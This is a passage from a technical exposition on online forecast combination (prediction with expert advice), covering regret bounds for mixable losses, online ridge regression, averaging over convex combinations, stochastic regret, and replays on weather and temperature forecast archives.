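replaced by 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. If the expert who says 1 has weight 0.9 and the expert who says 0 has weight 0.1, the weighted average is 0.9 but this formula gives 0.85. The forecast moves towards the middle, which limits the damage if the favoured expert turns out to be wrong.

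Warmuth (2006), in *Online Learning and Bregman Divergences*, lists the constants in front of ln N for both kinds of forecast:

| Loss | Weighted average | Best choice of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy (includes log loss) | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error | 2 | ½ |
| Hellinger loss | 1 | 0.71 |

Haussler and colleagues prove that no method can improve the constants in the last column when N and T are both large.

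Absolute error is not mixable for any η. If two experts with equal weight forecast 0 and 1, a suitable forecast p would need both exp(−ηp) and exp(−η(1 − p)) to be at least (1 + exp(−η))/2. Their product would then be at least ((1 + exp(−η))/2)², which is larger than exp(−η) because the arithmetic mean of 1 and exp(−η) exceeds their geometric mean. But the product equals exp(−η) for every p, so no p meets both conditions.

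### What a fixed combination costs to learn

Constant regret against the best expert does not guarantee constant regret against the best fixed combination. Even with squared error, exponential weights ended up copying expert B in the repeated four-day example, and its loss exceeded that of the best combination by about 1 per round.

A rough calculation suggests regret of order N ln T for curved losses. Convex weights on N experts have N − 1 free numbers, and with noisy data, t rounds typically determine each of them to within about 1/√t. Near the minimum of a curved loss, an error of that size raises the loss by about its square, 1/t. Summing 1/t over T rounds gives about ln T for each free number, and so a total of order N ln T. When the loss rises in proportion to the error itself, as it can for absolute error, the sum of 1/√t gives order √T again.

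Even follow the leader can reach the logarithmic rate here. It did badly on absolute error because the leader jumped between two experts. In the game of guessing a number between 0 and 1 under squared error, the leader is the mean of the past outcomes, and round t moves that mean by at most 1/t. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that the regret is at most the total loss the forecaster would have saved by using each round's new leader instead of the old one. Squared error changes at most twice as fast as the forecast, so each round t after the first adds at most 2/t. They extend the result to other smooth, strongly curved losses, with a bound that does not grow with the number of dimensions. But the result covers only constant forecasts, and experts' forecasts change from day to day.

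### Online ridge regression

For squared error and arbitrary linear weights, the standard method is a version of ridge regression that Volodya Vovk and, independently, Katy Azoury and Manfred Warmuth published in 2001. Write xₜ for the vector of the N experts' forecasts in round t, and choose a penalty λ > 0. Each round goes as follows:

1. Receive xₜ and compute the matrix Aₜ = λI + Σₛ xₛxₛᵀ, summing over all rounds up to and including t. I is the identity matrix.
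2. Compute bₜ₋₁ = Σₛ yₛxₛ, summing over the earlier rounds only.
3. Use the weights wₜ = Aₜ⁻¹bₜ₋₁ and forecast ŷₜ = wₜ·xₜ.

Ordinary ridge regression would use Aₜ₋₁ in step 3. Orabona explains that including the current forecasts is equivalent to adding the current round to the data with an imagined outcome of 0. *Universal Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) shows that this divides the ordinary ridge forecast by 1 + uₜ, where uₜ = xₜᵀAₜ₋₁⁻¹xₜ. This uₜ is large when the current forecasts are unlike any seen before. Past data then provide little information about the right weights, so the method shrinks its forecast toward 0.

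It plays safe by moving towards zero, which is a poor guess for a temperature. A simple remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as one expert's forecast, from the outcome and from all the forecasts, and to add it back at the end. In the four-day example with B as the baseline, expert A is always 4° above B, and the method learns how much of that difference to add. With λ = 1, it gives:

| Round | Correction to B that would have been right | Online ridge regression | Ordinary ridge regression |
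|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Total squared error | | 4.32 | 4.24 |

The best fixed mix loses 2. Ordinary ridge regression happens to do slightly better over these four days, but its guarantee is weaker. If outcomes lie between −Y and Y and no vector xₜ is longer than X, the online version satisfies, for every weight vector q,

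R_T(q) ≤ λ‖q‖² + N·Y² ln(1 + T·X²/(λN)).

*A Memory Efficient Unified Algorithm for Online Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses this form with λ = 1/S², where S is an upper bound on the length of q, which makes the first term at most 1. According to *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009), the corresponding bound for ordinary ridge regression has 4Y² in place of Y², and the forecaster must clip its forecasts to [−Y, Y].

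The logarithm arises for the same reason as in the rough calculation. Apart from the penalty term, round t adds at most Y²·xₜᵀAₜ⁻¹xₜ to the regret. With a single expert who always forecasts 1, this bound is Y²/(λ + t), and summed over T rounds it is at most Y² ln(1 + T/λ).

The forecaster doesn't need to know Y or T, and *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (2024) notes that the rate is optimal up to constants. But the bound depends on λ and on the size of the experts' forecasts, and becomes vacuous as λ goes to zero. *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (2026) analyses the method without a penalty and avoids this dependence, but its bound holds only with high probability and under a smoothness assumption on the data.

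Low regret against fixed weights does not help when the best weights change, as in the earlier example with long runs of 0s and 1s. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* gives a case where the outcomes switch from −1 to +1 halfway through and the method adapts too slowly.

### Averaging over every combination

A different method works for any exp-concave loss. It treats every convex combination as an expert in its own right, gives all of them equal starting weight, and applies exponential weights to this infinite pool. Sums over experts become integrals over combinations, and the few-line proof goes through unchanged. The forecaster's total loss is at most

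−(1/η) × ln(average over all q of exp(−η × total loss of q)).

With finitely many experts, the best one held a share 1/N of the starting weight. A single point among infinitely many has no share at all, so the proof counts the combinations near the best one, q*. Shrink the whole set of convex weights towards q* by a factor ε, which gives the combinations (1 − ε)q* + εq′ for all convex q′. The set has N − 1 dimensions, so this small copy holds a share ε^(N−1) of the starting weight. If losses are convex and lie between 0 and 1, each combination in the copy loses at most εT more than q* over the whole series. Hence

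regret against the best fixed combination ≤ ((N − 1)/η)·ln(1/ε) + εT.

With ε = 1/T, the combinations in the copy lose at most 1 more than q* and hold a share T^(−(N−1)), so the regret is at most ((N − 1)/η) ln T + 1. The best choice, ε = (N − 1)/(ηT), lowers this bound a little. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give the argument in this form with N in place of N − 1, but N − 1 is enough because the weights sum to one.

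The next table compares guarantees on how far the forecaster's average squared error can exceed that of the best fixed combination of ten experts. It assumes that forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1. For online ridge regression, λ = 1 and the forecaster first subtracts ½ from every forecast and outcome, so Y = ½.

| Rounds | Gradient trick | Average over combinations, η = ½ | Same with the mixable forecast, η = 2 | Online ridge regression |
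|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.068 | 0.090 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| 100,000 | 0.0068 | 0.0017 | 0.00050 | 0.00026 |

After 1,000 rounds, a logarithmic rate with a large constant still gives a worse guarantee than the √T method. Online ridge regression has the best guarantee in every row.

### Log loss and portfolios

Researchers first studied such rates for log loss, which is −ln p if p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. With η = 1, exp(−η · loss) equals p, so exponential weights coincide with Bayes' rule, and the regret against the best of N experts is at most ln N. In data compression, this regret is the extra length of a code built without knowing the best expert.

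For a smooth family of probability models with k parameters, Jorma Rissanen obtained a regret of about (k/2) ln T. Haussler and colleagues connect this to the finite case by rounding each parameter to a precision of about 1/√T. This barely increases the loss and leaves about T^(k/2) models, and the logarithm of that number is (k/2) ln T.

Cover's universal portfolio is the volume argument with money. Each fixed mix of N assets, rebalanced daily, is one expert, and its loss for a day is minus the logarithm of the factor by which its wealth grew. The universal portfolio splits the initial money evenly among all fixed mixes and leaves each share to grow, so its final wealth is the average over all mixes. Log loss has no upper limit, but a mix in the small copy puts at least 1 − ε of its money where q* would put it. It therefore keeps at least (1 − ε)^T of the best mix's wealth, which is at least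 1/e if ε = 1/(T + 1). The regret is then at most

(N − 1) ln(T + 1) + 1.

For two assets and 10,000 trading days, this regret bound is 10.2, which allows a daily growth rate about 0.1% below that of the best fixed mix. The daily gap shrinks as T grows, but a regret of 10.2 in log wealth still allows the best fixed mix to end with about 27,000 times as much money.

### Mixtures of weather forecasts

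Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *AdaWeather*, apply the volume argument to forecasts that give a whole probability distribution for the temperature over India. Their pool has five ensemble systems, three of them machine-learned, and in one version also a neural network that they trained on past forecasts. Each expert states a function F(z), the probability that the temperature will be at most z. The loss is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For temperatures in a known range from a to b, it is

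CRPS(F, y) = ∫ₐᵇ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz,

where 1{z ≥ y} is 1 if z is at least the observed temperature y and 0 otherwise. At each threshold z, this is the squared error of a yes-or-no forecast.

If an expert is certain of a single temperature x, the CRPS is |x − y|, the same loss that led to the √T floor. But the forecaster may forecast a distribution. Suppose one expert is certain of 0° and another of 1°. If either is right, a point forecast of ½° has a loss of ½, while a distribution with half its probability on each temperature has a loss of ¼.

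Squared error is 2-mixable at each threshold, and combining the thresholds makes CRPS mixable with η = 2/(b − a). Vladimir V'yugin and Vladimir Trunov had used this to compete with the best single expert. Dhanuka and colleagues extend it to all mixtures F_p = Σᵢ pᵢFᵢ, where p is a vector of convex weights. Their algorithm, VT-MOS, does the following in each round:

1. It gives each mixture p the weight exp(−2S(p)/(b − a)), where S(p) is the mixture's total CRPS so far.
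2. At each temperature z, it forecasts the probability F̂(z) = ½ + ¼ ln(G₁/G₀). G₁ is the weighted average of exp(−2(1 − F_p(z))²) over all mixtures, and G₀ is the weighted average of exp(−2F_p(z)²).
3. It observes the temperature and adds each mixture's CRPS to S(p).

Step 2 is the mixable forecast for squared error, with F_p(z) in place of an expert's forecast. (The algorithm as printed has exp(−2S(p)) in step 1, which agrees with the theorem only if b − a = 1.)

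Their theorem states that the regret against the best fixed mixture satisfies

regret ≤ ((b − a)(N − 1)/2)·ln T + C,

where C does not depend on T. This is the volume bound with η = 2/(b − a), and the shrinking argument above shows that C = b − a is enough.

With five experts, a range of 50 °C and 730 daily forecasts, the theorem bounds the average excess at 0.97 °C, while the gradient trick bounds it at 3.3 °C. The method's average CRPS in the tests described later is about 0.5 °C, so neither guarantee explains its accuracy there. A narrower range, such as that of one city in one season, would lower the bound in proportion.

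The leading constant may also be twice as large as necessary. For two experts who are always certain of 0 and 1, CRPS reduces to squared error. Dhanuka and colleagues cite Yoav Freund's result that the best possible regret in this case is about ¼ ln T, while their own theorem gives ½ ln T. The difference depends on where the best mixture lies. If the best mixture gives some expert zero weight, the loss may rise in proportion to the distance from it, and only mixtures within about 1/T are nearly as good. In Freund's case, the loss is flat at the best mixture and rises with the square of the distance, so all mixtures within about 1/√T are nearly as good, which halves the power of T.

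The theorem assumes that the algorithm computes the averages over all mixtures exactly. In practice, it draws 1,000 random mixtures once and averages over those. Dhanuka and colleagues compared the resulting probabilities with those from 32,000 draws, over 90 rounds, and found a typical difference of 0.013. They say this error falls as 1/√M, where M is the number of draws. But increasing M from 100 to 4,000 reduced the error only from 0.023 to 0.011, while a 1/√M rate would have cut it by a factor of more than six.

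With a fixed set of draws, the algorithm is the finite method with 1,000 experts. Its regret against the best of the drawn mixtures is at most ((b − a)/2) ln 1,000, whatever T is. But the true best mixture may be better than any of them by an amount per round that does not shrink as T grows, so the logarithmic guarantee does not apply to the practical algorithm. For five experts and 730 rounds, the small copy in the proof takes up about 3.5 × 10⁻¹² of the volume, so 1,000 draws will almost certainly miss it. The gap may well be too small to matter in practice, because CRPS changes slowly near a good mixture.

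### Why 1/√T remains the usual target

The factor of N matters little with five experts, but with 500 it can make the logarithmic bound useless. For N = 500 and T = 1,000, N ln T is about 3,450, which is more than the largest possible total loss when the loss per round is at most 1. √(T ln N) is only about 79. The logarithmic bound is still too large with more careful constants. In the setting of the table above, online ridge regression guarantees a regret of at most 692, but a forecaster who always predicts ½ never loses more than 250 in total. The gradient trick guarantees a regret of at most 111.

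Gerchinovitz and Yu (2011), in *Adaptive and optimal online linear regression on ℓ1-balls*, locate the crossover between the two rates. They study squared error when the absolute weights of the comparator sum to at most U, forecasts lie between −X and X, and outcomes lie between −Y and Y. The minimax regret changes character around

N = √T·U·X/(2Y).

The regret is of order N·Y² times a logarithm that grows with T when the number of experts N is below a crossover point, and grows like U·X·Y·√T, apart from logarithmic factors, when N is above it. Convex weights have U = 1, so if forecasts and outcomes have the same range, the crossover is near N = √T/2, or about 16 experts for 1,000 rounds and 50 for 10,000. The French temperature study, with eleven experts and about 1,250 days, is just below the crossover. For Gaillard's 133 electricity experts to be below it, they would need about 71,000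 rounds, or eight years of hourly forecasts.

These numbers give only the order of magnitude. In the table's setting, the explicit bounds for online ridge regression and the gradient trick cross at about 65 experts for 1,000 rounds, not 16. The constants in Gerchinovitz and Yu's own upper bounds are larger still. Once N exceeds about T/67, their logarithmic bound is worse than the trivial one for always forecasting 0, so the change of rate disappears. Their lower bound matches the upper one up to logarithmic factors, but they choose T, U and X to suit the proof and leave open whether the lower bound holds for every combination. Its proof uses independent random data, so learning many weights is hard even without an adversary.

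Many users also need losses without curvature, such as absolute error and the quantile loss. The quantile loss scores forecasts of a quantile, such as the level that demand will exceed one day in ten. It grows in proportion to the error, at one rate when the outcome is above the forecast and another when it is below, so its graph is two straight lines. For the median, it is half the absolute error, so the coin-flip argument applies directly.

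The remaining obstacle is computation. Exponential weights with the gradient trick stores N numbers and does about N operations per round. Online ridge regression stores an N × N matrix and does about N² operations per round, which is easy for ten experts but not for thousands, or for a service that runs a separate combiner at every grid point. The method behind Gerchinovitz and Yu's sharpest bound for large pools is impractical because it averages over roughly N^√T combinations, more than 10³¹ for ten experts and 1,000 rounds. For practical use above the crossover, they recommend the gradient trick on a doubled pool of positive and negative experts, which is nearly optimal there and can set its own parameters without being given X, Y or T.

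Log loss involves the same trade-off between regret and computation. In *Soft-Bayes*, Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019) review the methods with logarithmic regret against the best fixed mixture. Averaging over all mixtures requires a slow sampling procedure, and they think a version with only about N operations per round is unlikely to exist. The online Newton step is faster but still needs about N² operations per round. The gradient trick is fast but can fail badly here, because the slope of log loss has no upper limit. If an expert with almost no weight gives the outcome a high probability, a single update can move nearly all the weight to that expert.

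Their own rule multiplies each expert's weight by 1 − η + ηpᵢ/p, where pᵢ and p are the probabilities that the expert and the forecaster gave to the outcome, so no weight can rise by more than η in one round. The rule needs only about N operations per round and works on every sequence, but its guaranteed regret is of order √(NT ln N).

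## Simulations with random losses

The √T bounds in the earlier sections hold even when an opponent picks the losses to mislead the forecaster. Suppose instead that the losses are random and each expert's expected loss stays the same from round to round. Regret then depends mainly on the gap Δ, the difference in expected loss between the best expert and the runner-up. If Δ is positive, the best expert's lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while chance fluctuations grow only with its square root. After a while, a good rule rarely follows the wrong expert, and its regret against the best expert stops growing.

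### Two experts with a gap

Suppose expert A loses 1 with probability 0.3 and expert B loses 1 with probability 0.4, independently in every round, and both lose 0 otherwise. Follow the leader will choose B in about 23 rounds on average, however long the series, and nearly all of these fall within the first 300. Each adds an average of 0.1 to the regret, the difference between the two experts' expected losses, so the expected regret levels off at about 2.3. For comparison, the worst-case regret bound for exponential weights is 59 over 10,000 rounds.

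For two experts, the regret of follow the leader levels off at about V/(2Δ), where Δ is the gap between their expected losses and V is the variance of the difference between their losses in one round. Halving the gap doubles the regret, because each wrong choice adds half as much regret but there are four times as many wrong choices. The coin that landed on 1 with probability 50.5% had a gap of 0.01 and a V of about 1. Its regret was 26 after 10,000 rounds and would level off near 50 if the series continued with the same coin.

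This works only if the forecaster sees every expert's loss. *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018) points out that follow the leader has linear regret if it sees only the loss of the expert it chose. After an unlucky start, it may never choose the best expert again.

### Many experts

For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a chance of at most exp(−tΔ²/2) that a given rival is level with or ahead of the best of N experts after t rounds. The sum of these bounds over all rivals falls below one only after about 2 ln(N − 1)/Δ² rounds, or 439 rounds for ten experts and a gap Δ of 0.1. Before that, the total weight on the wrong experts is still at most one, so the number of experts enters the bound only through its logarithm.

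Degenne and Perchet proved a bound of order ln(N)/Δ for follow the leader in 2016, for losses that are independent from round to round. They measured regret against the expert with the lowest expected loss. Ballarin and colleagues give an explicit version for regret against the best expert in hindsight, who may have been lucky:

expected regret ≤ (4 + 4 ln(N − 1) + ln N)/Δ.

The last term, ln(N)/Δ, covers that luck. Experts' losses in the same round may depend on each other.

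For ten experts and a gap of 0.1, the bound is 151. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2018) simulates such a case, in which one expert has a loss of 1 with probability 0.3, two with probability 0.4 and seven with probability 0.5. If we sum the two-expert calculation over the other nine experts, we find that follow the leader's expected regret in this case levels off below 13.

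### Exponential weights on random losses

One might expect exponential weights to do much worse, since its learning rate guards against an opponent. Mourtada and Gaïffas proved that this depends on how the rate is set. With ηₜ = 2√(ln(N)/t), which falls as the rounds go by, the expected regret against the expert with the lowest expected loss is at most (4 ln N + 25)/Δ for three or more experts. Ballarin and colleagues add the term for luck, which gives

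expected regret ≤ (5 ln N + 25)/Δ.

The proof treats early and late rounds separately. In the first 8 ln(N)/Δ² rounds, noise may make another expert look best, and the worst-case bound limits the regret. After that, the best expert very probably leads every other expert by at least half the expected margin. The learning rate is still large enough for such a lead to drive the other experts' weights towards zero, and the sum of those weights over all later rounds is finite.

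An extreme example shows how much the schedule matters. One expert always loses 0 and another always loses 1, for 10,000 rounds.

| Learning rate | Total regret |
|---|---|
| Falling, 2√(ln(N)/t) | 1.1 |
| Fixed, tuned to the horizon | 29.7 |
| Doubling trick | 94 |

The fixed rate is small because the horizon is long, so the weights take hundreds of rounds to move. The doubling trick repeats this delay after every restart. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that the fixed rate and the doubling trick both have regret of order √T even in this easy case, and they recommend the falling rate even to a forecaster who knows T. The falling rate's worst-case bound, √(T ln N), is about 41% larger than that of the tuned fixed rate.

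For ten experts and a gap of 0.1, the theorem's bound on regret with the falling rate is 365. The worst-case bound for the same rule stays below that until about 58,000 rounds, or 160 years of daily forecasts, and the bound for the tuned fixed rate stays below it until about 116,000. So the theorem shows that regret stops growing, but for most practical horizons the worst-case bound is a tighter limit on its size. The term 25/Δ, a rough limit on the regret in the second phase, contributes 250 of the 365. In the simulation with ten experts, the falling rate had a small, constant regret, close to that of follow the leader.

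Mourtada and Gaïffas show that no rule can improve on the order ln(N)/Δ, because for every rule there are random losses with gap Δ on which the regret is at least ln(N)/(256Δ). In the same example, this lower bound is only 0.09, so the theoretical bounds leave a very wide range that simulations can narrow.

### When the lead grows slowly

Mourtada and Gaïffas prove a similar bound without assuming that losses are random. It holds for any sequence in which, from some round on, the best expert's cumulative loss after t rounds is at least Δt lower than every other expert's.

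Regret may keep growing if the better expert's lead grows too slowly. *Learning The Best Expert Efficiently* (Anderson and Leith, 2019) gives an example in which one expert's losses alternate between −1 and 1 while the other loses 1/(2√t) in round t, so the first expert's lead grows only like √t. With a learning rate of 1/√t, the lead times the rate stays near 1, so the worse expert keeps a weight of about 0.27 and the regret grows like √T.

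The falling rate also does poorly in easy cases where the gap is small but there is almost no noise. Suppose expert B always loses exactly 0.01 more than expert A. Follow the leader finds A after one round, and its total regret is 0.005. With exponential weights and the falling rate, regret is about 25 after 10,000 rounds and eventually approaches 59. The weights depend on the size of A's lead but don't take into account that the lead is completely reliable.

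AdaHedge, which sets its learning rate from the observed losses, has a total regret of about 0.008 here. Multiplying all losses by a constant does not change its weights, so it behaves as if B always lost 1 more than A. The second-order rules of Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven also benefit from low noise. Their regret stays bounded, however small the gap, as long as the expected squared difference in loss between each rival and the best expert is at most a fixed multiple of the expected difference.

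Some loss sequences are difficult for AdaHedge too. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* tests it on two experts over 1,000 rounds, using artificial losses that follow a fixed, nonrandom pattern. One pattern is the alternating sequence on which follow the leader does badly. A second differs only at the start, where one expert gets a lead it never loses. Follow the leader's regret then drops from about 500 to ½, while AdaHedge's keeps growing slowly, much as it did on the first pattern. Exponential weights with a fixed rate tuned to the horizon has a regret of about 10.

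In a third pattern, the better expert's lead grows like t^0.4, and the experts' total losses after 1,000 rounds are 508 and 492. Follow the leader does very well again, as does exponential weights with a rate of 1. AdaHedge and exponential weights with the tuned rate do poorly because their learning rates are too low for such a small lead to shift much weight to the better expert.

The same paper proposes a compromise called FlipFlop, which alternates between follow the leader and AdaHedge. Its regret is at most 5.64 times follow the leader's regret, plus 4.64, and is of order √(T ln N) at worst. In the simulations, its regret was bounded on the second pattern and low on the third.

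If two experts tie for the lowest expected loss, the gap is zero and the bounds above become infinite. Mourtada and Gaïffas simulated two experts who lose 1 with probability 0.5 and eight who lose 1 with probability 0.7. Regret grew like √T for every rule, since one of the two best experts always turns out luckier than the other. Regret was still lower for follow the leader, AdaHedge and the falling rate, which quickly dropped the eight weaker experts.

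### Losses that depend on the past

Forecast errors often persist: a model that is too warm today is likely to be too warm tomorrow. Ballarin and colleagues extend the theory to such losses, provided that the dependence fades fast enough. They measure it by φₙ, the most that knowing everything up to now can change the probability of any event n or more rounds ahead. With θ = 1 + 4(φ₁ + φ₂ + …), using the largest such sum for any expert, follow the leader satisfies

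expected regret ≤ 3 + 8θ(ln N + 4)/Δ²,

if there is a single best expert and there are no ties for the lead after the first round. The bound for exponential weights with the falling rate also contains a term of order 1/Δ². Neither bound depends on T.

The square appears because the proof for follow the leader counts each change of leader as up to 1 unit of regret. With independent losses, following the wrong expert for one round adds only that expert's gap to the regret on average. This calculation fails when past losses help predict the current one, because the forecaster's choice also depends on past losses.

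To test the bounds, Ballarin and colleagues simulated 100 experts over 1,000 rounds. The best expert has an expected loss of 0.3, the runner-up 0.3 + Δ, and the other 98 experts 0.4 + Δ. Each expert's deviation from its expected loss is q times its previous deviation plus fresh noise, and this deviation has an overall standard deviation of 0.107. They tried six values of Δ from 0.01 to 0.3 and six values of q from 0 to 0.45, with 500 runs for each of the 36 pairs.

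For a gap of 0.05, the smallest of their bounds come to:

| Rule | q = 0 | q = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the leader | 462 | 1.0 million |
| Exponential weights, falling rate | 961 | 6.1 million |

With losses between 0 and 1, no rule's regret can exceed 1,000 over 1,000 rounds, and the worst-case bound for the falling rate is 68. If the losses are independent, follow the leader's true expected regret is below 10, by a rough calculation.

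In the simulations, average regret rose as the gap shrank, as the bounds predict. But for both rules it hardly changed with q, while the bounds grew more than a thousandfold. This may be partly because noise was low: 98 of the 100 experts were worse than the best by at least one standard deviation of a single loss. The values of q were also moderate, because the formula Ballarin and colleagues use to calculate the bounds requires q below ½. Persistence multiplies the variance of a long average by about (1 + q)/(1 − q), which is 2.6 for q = 0.45 but 19 for q = 0.9. The experiment therefore does not rule out a large effect of persistence when losses are noisier or more persistent.

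### Forecasts from random regressions

The other experiment by Ballarin and colleagues simulates forecasts and outcomes instead of losses. The outcome is the average of 30 random predictors plus noise with variance 1. Each expert is a linear regression on a random selection of the predictors, fitted to 100, 300 or 500 past observations and then left unchanged for 1,000 test rounds. The pool contains 10, 100 or 200 such experts and, in half of the 108 designs, also the ideal predictor, which uses all 30 predictors with their true coefficients. Each design has 500 runs.

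The next table gives mean squared error divided by that of the best single expert in hindsight, for 300 past observations and the more persistent of two sets of predictors. The mixed pools contain equal numbers of experts with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 predictors.

| Rule | Ideal included, 5 predictors each | No ideal, 5 each | No ideal, mixed | No ideal, 29 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.478 | 0.974 | 1.023 | 1.008 |
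| Weights from recent errors | 1.436 | 0.963 | 1.007 | 1.005 |
| Follow the leader | 1.009 | 1.031 | 1.033 | 1.018 |
| Exponential weights, falling rate | 1.008 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| AdaHedge | 1.009 | 0.988 | 0.982 | 1.003 |

Including the ideal predictor adds an expert with a mean squared error of 1, far below the minimum of 1.58 for an expert with five predictors. The three online rules quickly shift most of their weight to it. A loss ratio of 1.009 corresponds to a regret of about 9 over 1,000 rounds. The plain average keeps giving weight to the poor experts, so its error stays high.

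Without the ideal predictor, the five-predictor experts are about equally good, and each uses different information. Averaging many of them lowers the mean squared error to about 1.49, so the plain average beats every individual expert. Follow the leader uses one expert at a time, so it doesn't benefit from averaging. AdaHedge spreads its weight enough to beat the best expert, but not enough to match the plain average.

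Squared errors have no upper limit in this design, so the theorems above do not cover it. More simulations would estimate typical regret more precisely, but they would not reveal the worst sequence or show how often real experts differ by a clear, stable gap. In both experiments, each expert's expected loss stays constant throughout the test.

The gap between single experts in the second column does not generally carry over to the best fixed combination. The rules in this experiment do not use the gradient trick, so they compete only with the best expert. Using the trick would make the best fixed combination the target, but it would also remove the gap between the experts in that combination if there are several. They must all have the same expected linearised loss at the combination, because otherwise moving weight between them would improve it. Regret against such a combination can still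 grow more slowly than √T, but only for another reason, such as the curvature of squared error.

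## Tests on recorded forecasts

In the simulations of the previous section, each expert's expected loss stayed constant. Real experts' expected losses vary more, because weather services update their models and customers change how they use electricity. To test a combining rule on real forecasts, researchers run it through an archive of expert forecasts and outcomes in chronological order, then work out which fixed combination would have done best. This measures both parts of the rule's average error, the comparator's loss and the regret.

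### How a replay works

In each round, the rule receives that round's forecasts and the outcomes of earlier rounds, but nothing later. The researcher finds the comparator after the last round. For squared error this is easy. If eᵢₜ is expert i's error in round t, a combination whose weights sum to one has the error Σᵢ qᵢeᵢₜ, so its total loss is

Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢqⱼSᵢⱼ, where Sᵢⱼ = Σₜ eᵢₜeⱼₜ.

The best weights depend only on the N × N table S, however long the series is. In the four-day example, expert A's errors were 3, 2, 4 and 3, and expert B's were −1, −2, 0 and −1. The entries of S are therefore 38 for A with itself, 6 for B with itself and −10 for A with B. A weight of (6 + 10)/(38 + 6 + 20) = ¼ on A minimizes the loss and gives the total of 2 found earlier. Dhanuka and colleagues use a similar formula for CRPS, which is also quadratic in the weights.

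The experts must not have been trained on data from the test period either. Dhanuka and colleagues trained their neural network on 2019–2022, used 2023 for validation and tested on 2024–2025. They chose these years partly because two of the machine-learned weather models had been trained on data up to 2018 and 2022. Brégère and Huard likewise fitted their forecasting models to older consumption data before starting the combiners. Without this separation, an expert could be far more accurate in the replay than in use, and the combiner would give it too much weight.

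### Temperature at 33 French stations

Pfitzner and colleagues replayed forecasts for 33 French weather stations from 30 March 2020 to 3 September 2023, about 1,250 days. The forecasts covered 18 lead times between 6 and 84 hours, which makes 594 pairs of station and lead time, each with its own combiner and comparators. The pool had eleven experts up to 48 hours and nine beyond that, where it had no forecasts from AROME, a fine-scale regional model.

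The table gives the published RMSE for all stations and lead times together. The other columns follow from squaring it.

| Method | RMSE (°C) | Mean squared error (°C²) | Regret per day against best expert | Regret per day against best convex combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein Online Aggregation (BOA) | 1.26 | 1.59 | −0.29 | 0.07 |
| BOA with gradient trick | 1.24 | 1.54 | −0.34 | 0.02 |
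| Exponential weights | 1.27 | 1.61 | −0.26 | 0.10 |
| Exponential weights with gradient trick | 1.25 | 1.56 | −0.31 | 0.05 |
| Plain average | 1.41 | 1.99 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Best expert | 1.37 | 1.88 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Best convex combination | 1.23 | 1.51 | −0.36 | 0 |

For BOA without the gradient trick, the split is

1.588 = 1.513 + 0.075.

The approximation error, which is the average error of the best fixed combination, is 1.513 °C². Regret adds 0.075 °C² per day, about 5% of the total. A better learning rule could therefore remove very little of the error without going beyond fixed weights, but new experts could remove more.

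The gradient trick reduces BOA's regret to about 0.025 °C² per day, less than 2% of its error. The published RMSEs have only two decimals, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.05 °C².

The trick helped MLpol most. This rule weights each expert by the positive part of the regret against it and gives each its own learning rate. Its RMSE fell from 1.38 °C, slightly worse than the best expert, to 1.24 °C. A related rule, MLprod, improved from 1.31 to 1.25 °C. Without the trick, exponential weights beat both rules, although MLpol and MLprod have second-order bounds. Pfitzner and colleagues conclude that regret bounds alone are not enough to choose a rule and that users have to try several on their own data.

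They also tested whether the differences could be due to chance, correcting for the number of tests. With the gradient trick, BOA had a significantly lower squared error than the best expert for all 594 pairs, and significantly lower than the plain average for 99.7% of them. The best convex combination had a significantly lower squared error than BOA for 78.1% of the pairs.

That last comparison favours the combination, because its weights were chosen on the same outcomes used to score it. With ten free weights and 1,250 days, fitting the weights to chance errors lowers the mean squared error by roughly 10 × 1.5/1,250, or 0.012 °C². This estimate assumes that errors are independent from day to day and ignores the requirement that the weights be non-negative. It suggests that up to about half of BOA's measured regret of 0.025 °C² could come from choosing the combination's weights in hindsight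 rather than from slow learning.

The 594 pairs share the same weather models and the same three and a half years of weather, so they are not independent tests. BOA came out best, but one of the paper's authors invented it, and with the gradient trick its lead over exponential weights was significant for only 0.2% of pairs, or about one pair. The evidence that combining forecasts helps is much stronger than the evidence for any particular rule for combining them.

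### How loose the worst-case bound is

The worst-case bound calculated earlier for this pool, which assumes a largest error of 10 °C, limits the average excess of exponential weights over the best expert to 3.1 °C². The measured excess was −0.26 °C². The bound is nearly twice the rule's mean squared error of 1.61 °C².

The bound against the best convex combination is even looser. If the experts' forecasts for the same hour never differ by more than 10 °C, the linearised losses in one round span at most 200 °C². The bound is then 6.2 °C² per day, more than 100 times the measured 0.05 °C². Pfitzner and colleagues set the learning rate from the data instead of tuning it to the horizon, which can as much as double both bounds.

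Much of the gap arises because the bound allows for squared errors of 100 °C² every day, while 95% of the best expert's errors were below 2.8 °C, a squared error of 7.8 °C². The experts also tend to be wrong at the same time, so their losses differ less than the size of those losses suggests.

A second-order bound accounts for both of these facts. The experts in the best combination have a mean squared error of at least 1.88 °C² on average, and their combination has 1.51 °C², so by the identity for squared error they must differ from it by at least 0.6 °C (root mean square). Suppose that they typically differ from BOA's forecast by 0.7 °C, and that large errors are no more or less likely on days of large disagreement. The main term of the bound is then about 0.15 °C² per day. This is about six times the measured regret, but still small enough to be useful, since it would keep the RMSE below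 about 1.29 °C.

None of this directly tests how fast regret grows. A replay that reports regret at only one horizon cannot distinguish √T growth from ln T growth. To tell them apart, a study would have to recompute the best fixed combination at several horizons and show how regret against it changes.

### Shorter memory

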